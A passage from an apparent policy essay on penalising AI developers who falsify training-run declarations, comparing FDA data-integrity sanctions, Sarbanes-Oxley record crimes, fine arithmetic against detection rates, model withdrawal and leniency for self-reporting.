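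Even the shortest of these suspensions would span more than one generation of AI models, so a developer would have a strong reason to avoid one. But the FDA has imposed no new ones since 2011, although it has found plenty of falsified data since then, including in bioequivalence studies from Panexcell, Synchron and Synapse. It rejected the laboratories' studies instead.

The list is weak evidence on whether firms offend again. None of the eight firms that the FDA has removed since 2003 has returned to it, which is mildly encouraging, but the FDA has stopped adding firms, so it would not have added repeat offenders either. Ranbaxy, however, got into trouble again after agreeing to a consent decree in January 2012. The FDA blocked products from two more of its Indian plants, one in 2013 and the other in 2014. At the second plant, staff had retested failing materials until they passed.

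An AI regulator could copy the procedure only if developers needed something from the regulator, as drug companies need approval from the FDA. The policy doesn't compel companies to do anything, and the FDA acknowledged in 1991 that it would have to use its ordinary legal powers if a company declined to cooperate. Where developers don't need a licence to release a model, the law could instead bar them from starting any job above a certain size until the regulator has accepted their training declaration. After finding a false record, the regulator would stop accepting that developer's declarations until the developer had completed the audit and the repairs.

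### Import alerts, consent decrees and repair

The FDA can issue an import alert for a foreign plant, as it did for Intas. The agency can then detain shipments without testing each one, and the firm has to show that it has fixed its manufacturing. A model trained abroad doesn't pass through a port, but a regulator could forbid domestic cloud providers and businesses to offer it. That ban would be much harder to enforce if anyone could download the model's weights.

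Under a consent decree, the firm promises a court that it will make specific repairs, often supervised by an outside expert, and the court can hold it in contempt if it breaks the promise. A decree is therefore stronger than a letter promising improvements, which new management might ignore.

In its 2018 guidance, the FDA also advises firms with data-integrity problems to investigate them, assess the effects on data already submitted to the agency, and carry out a corrective plan across the company. The plan may include better computer systems and an anonymous reporting channel. It may also include an outside audit and the removal of those responsible, both of which the Application Integrity Policy calls for.

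The model would be the hardest thing for a developer to repair. Correcting the label on the hidden run makes the record true but doesn't remove whatever the model learned from that run. To remove it, the developer would have to return to the last checkpoint before the hidden run and repeat all the later training. If the later training used 2 million accelerator-hours, repeating it on all 1,200 accelerators would take about 69 days and use 20 times as much computing power as the hidden run, which used 100,000 accelerator-hours. The developer would also have to discard any transcripts or datasets that came from the hidden run, or the retrained model could learn the same behaviour from them.

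### Record offences in finance

After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents about its client, Congress created two new crimes in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. One of them, 18 U.S.C. 1519, carries up to 20 years in prison for knowingly destroying, altering or falsifying a record with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The offence also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so someone who shreds papers before an investigation opens can still be guilty.

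The section covers more than accountants and financial records. If Congress gave a federal agency the power to oversee training declarations, an engineer who altered a log to mislead that agency could probably be prosecuted under the existing law. A prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge and intent beyond reasonable doubt. The adulteration rule requires neither, so a regulator needs a rule like it as well as a criminal offence.

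The other crime, 18 U.S.C. 1520, applies to accountants who audit listed companies. They must keep their working papers for at least five years, and wilfully failing to do so carries up to ten years in prison. The statute would not cover auditors of training records, so Congress would have to pass an equivalent.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful. Without such a rule, a chief executive could blame subordinates for false accounts.

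Proving what an executive knew is difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive prosecuted for false certification, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of the company's finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. At an AI developer, the chief executive and the head of training should both sign the declaration. They should also certify that they have tested specific controls, such as the one that stops engineers from editing the logs of their own jobs. A prosecutor could check that second statement without proving what either of them knew about one run among 2,000.

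When a listed company finds a material error in its published accounts, it must warn investors not to rely on them and then issue a restatement with corrected figures. Stock-exchange rules in force since 2023 also require the company to recover bonuses that executives earned on the wrong figures, whether or not the executives were at fault. A developer could similarly restate a declaration by publishing the old and new entries side by side, with the reason for the change and a list of the affected models. Recovering bonuses would give executives a reason to question a training run that produced an unexpectedly good model.

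### Suspending a model that customers need

A regulator may hesitate to punish a supplier that people depend on. The FDA lets its reviewers continue reviewing a suspended firm's application if the product is medically necessary or if other firms can't supply enough of it. It can also exempt particular drugs from an import alert. It sometimes asks for products to be retested, for instance where a small difference in dose could harm the patient.

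Intas stopped production at the plant after the 2022 inspection, before the FDA issued its import alert or warning letter. The pause contributed to a shortage of the cancer drug cisplatin, according to Redica. A shortage can therefore begin before a regulator imposes any penalty, and the regulator then has to choose between medicine from a plant whose records it doesn't trust and no medicine.

Exemptions of this kind are humane, but they weaken deterrence most for the firms whose products people depend on most. A sole supplier knows that the regulator can hardly shut it down. A large AI developer might expect similar treatment if hospitals, banks and government offices had built their software around its model. It would probably be right, because switching the model off overnight could do more immediate harm than the false record had done.

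Unlike a drug maker, which can't quickly restore last year's production line, an AI developer can return to last year's model if it has kept the weights. The law could require every large developer to keep an earlier model, with a clean record, ready to serve its customers. The regulator could then withdraw a model whose records proved false and give customers a few weeks to move. Some would find the older model worse, and some software would need changes, but few customers would be left without a model. A rival's model is a less reliable substitute, because the rival may not have enough accelerators to take on millions of new users.

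The regulator should also stop new training before it withdraws a model from use. A ban on large training jobs does not disrupt customers' service on the first day, but the developer immediately starts to fall behind its competitors. If the hidden run had given the model a dangerous ability, though, the regulator would have to withdraw the model at once and accept the disruption.

### How large a fine would have to be

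Suppose a developer gains *G* from a false declaration, is caught with probability *p*, and pays a fine *F* if caught. If it weighs only money and keeps its gain either way, cheating pays whenever *G* is larger than *pF*. To deter it, the fine must satisfy:

*F* > *G* / *p*

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine must exceed ten times the gain. The table assumes a gain of $50 million and takes three of its detection rates from the earlier sampling example:

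| Chance of detection | How the auditor might reach it | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59 jobs, equal chances | 33 | $1.7 billion |
| 10% | Illustrative | 10 | $500 million |
| 40% | 59 draws, weighted by compute | 2.5 | $125 million |
| 86% | 299 draws, weighted by compute | 1.2 | $58 million |

Delay raises these figures. If the developer can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a fine paid after eight years, about as long as the Ranbaxy case took, costs it less than half as much in today's terms. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine would then have to exceed 21 times the gain. This assumes that every detected case ends in a fine; if half failed in court, the multiple would double.

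Existing limits on fines are well below what this arithmetic requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, that would deter a developer only if it stood to gain less than $100,000. The hidden run would cost $200,000 in computing power alone, assuming $2 per accelerator-hour, and a developer would hardly spend that unless it expected to gain at least as much. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros, which would deter gains of up to 60 million euros at the same chance of detection.

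Very large fines have limits as a deterrent. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a start-up already facing bankruptcy may gamble on not being caught. Judges and regulators are also reluctant to ruin a firm over one record. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 40 per cent cuts the fine needed to deter falsification by three-quarters, and better sampling costs far less than litigating a billion-dollar penalty.

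Penalties can also go beyond fines. Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, but an executive must serve a prison sentence personally. Losing the tainted model takes away the gain itself, and a ban on new training can make a developer lose its place in the market. A regulator can take away the model or ban new training without first estimating the gain, which nobody could do with much confidence for a single training run.

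### Leniency for developers that confess

Suppose a developer's managers discover that a team mislabelled a training run last year. They face a certain penalty if they report it and will probably escape one if they don't, so they have a reason to keep quiet. A trade comment on the FDA's policy made this argument in 1991 and pointed out that the US Defense Department counted voluntary disclosure in a contractor's favour. The FDA agreed that incentives to come forward were important but said they belonged in its policy on civil and criminal penalties. It also refused a general exception for companies that cooperated, so a company that confessed would still ordinarily lose approvals based on fraudulent data.

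The FDA's reason seems sound, since a confession doesn't make the data true. More generally, if those who confess get light penalties, a developer could cheat, use the model while it is ahead of its rivals, and report itself once the advantage has faded.

Regulators have reason to be lenient with developers that report their own false records, because auditors miss a great deal and insiders know where to look. A developer that comes forward spares the regulator the search and can produce checkpoints and messages that an outsider might never find. In cartel cases, competition authorities often waive the fine for the first company to confess, which gives each member a reason to report the others before they report it. A developer acting alone has no other company to fear in this way, but its employees and contractors might report it if they were offered rewards.

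The fine for a developer that reports itself has to be lower than the expected cost of staying silent, so that it has a reason to confess, but higher than its gain from cheating, so that cheating and then confessing isn't profitable. If the gain is $50 million, the chance of detection is 10 per cent and the full fine is $500 million, silence costs $50 million on average, and no fine meets both conditions. Raising the full fine to $750 million raises the average cost of silence to $75 million. The regulator can then set the fine for confessing at $60 million, which is less than the expected cost of silence but leaves the developer $10 million worse off than if it hadn't cheated.

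The discount for confessing should apply only to the fine. The developer would still have to withdraw the tainted checkpoints, repeat the later training and pay for the outside audit, because those steps repair the evidence and the model. To qualify, the developer should have to confess before the auditor draws the sample of jobs. Otherwise, it could wait to see which false records were drawn, confess to those and keep quiet about the rest.
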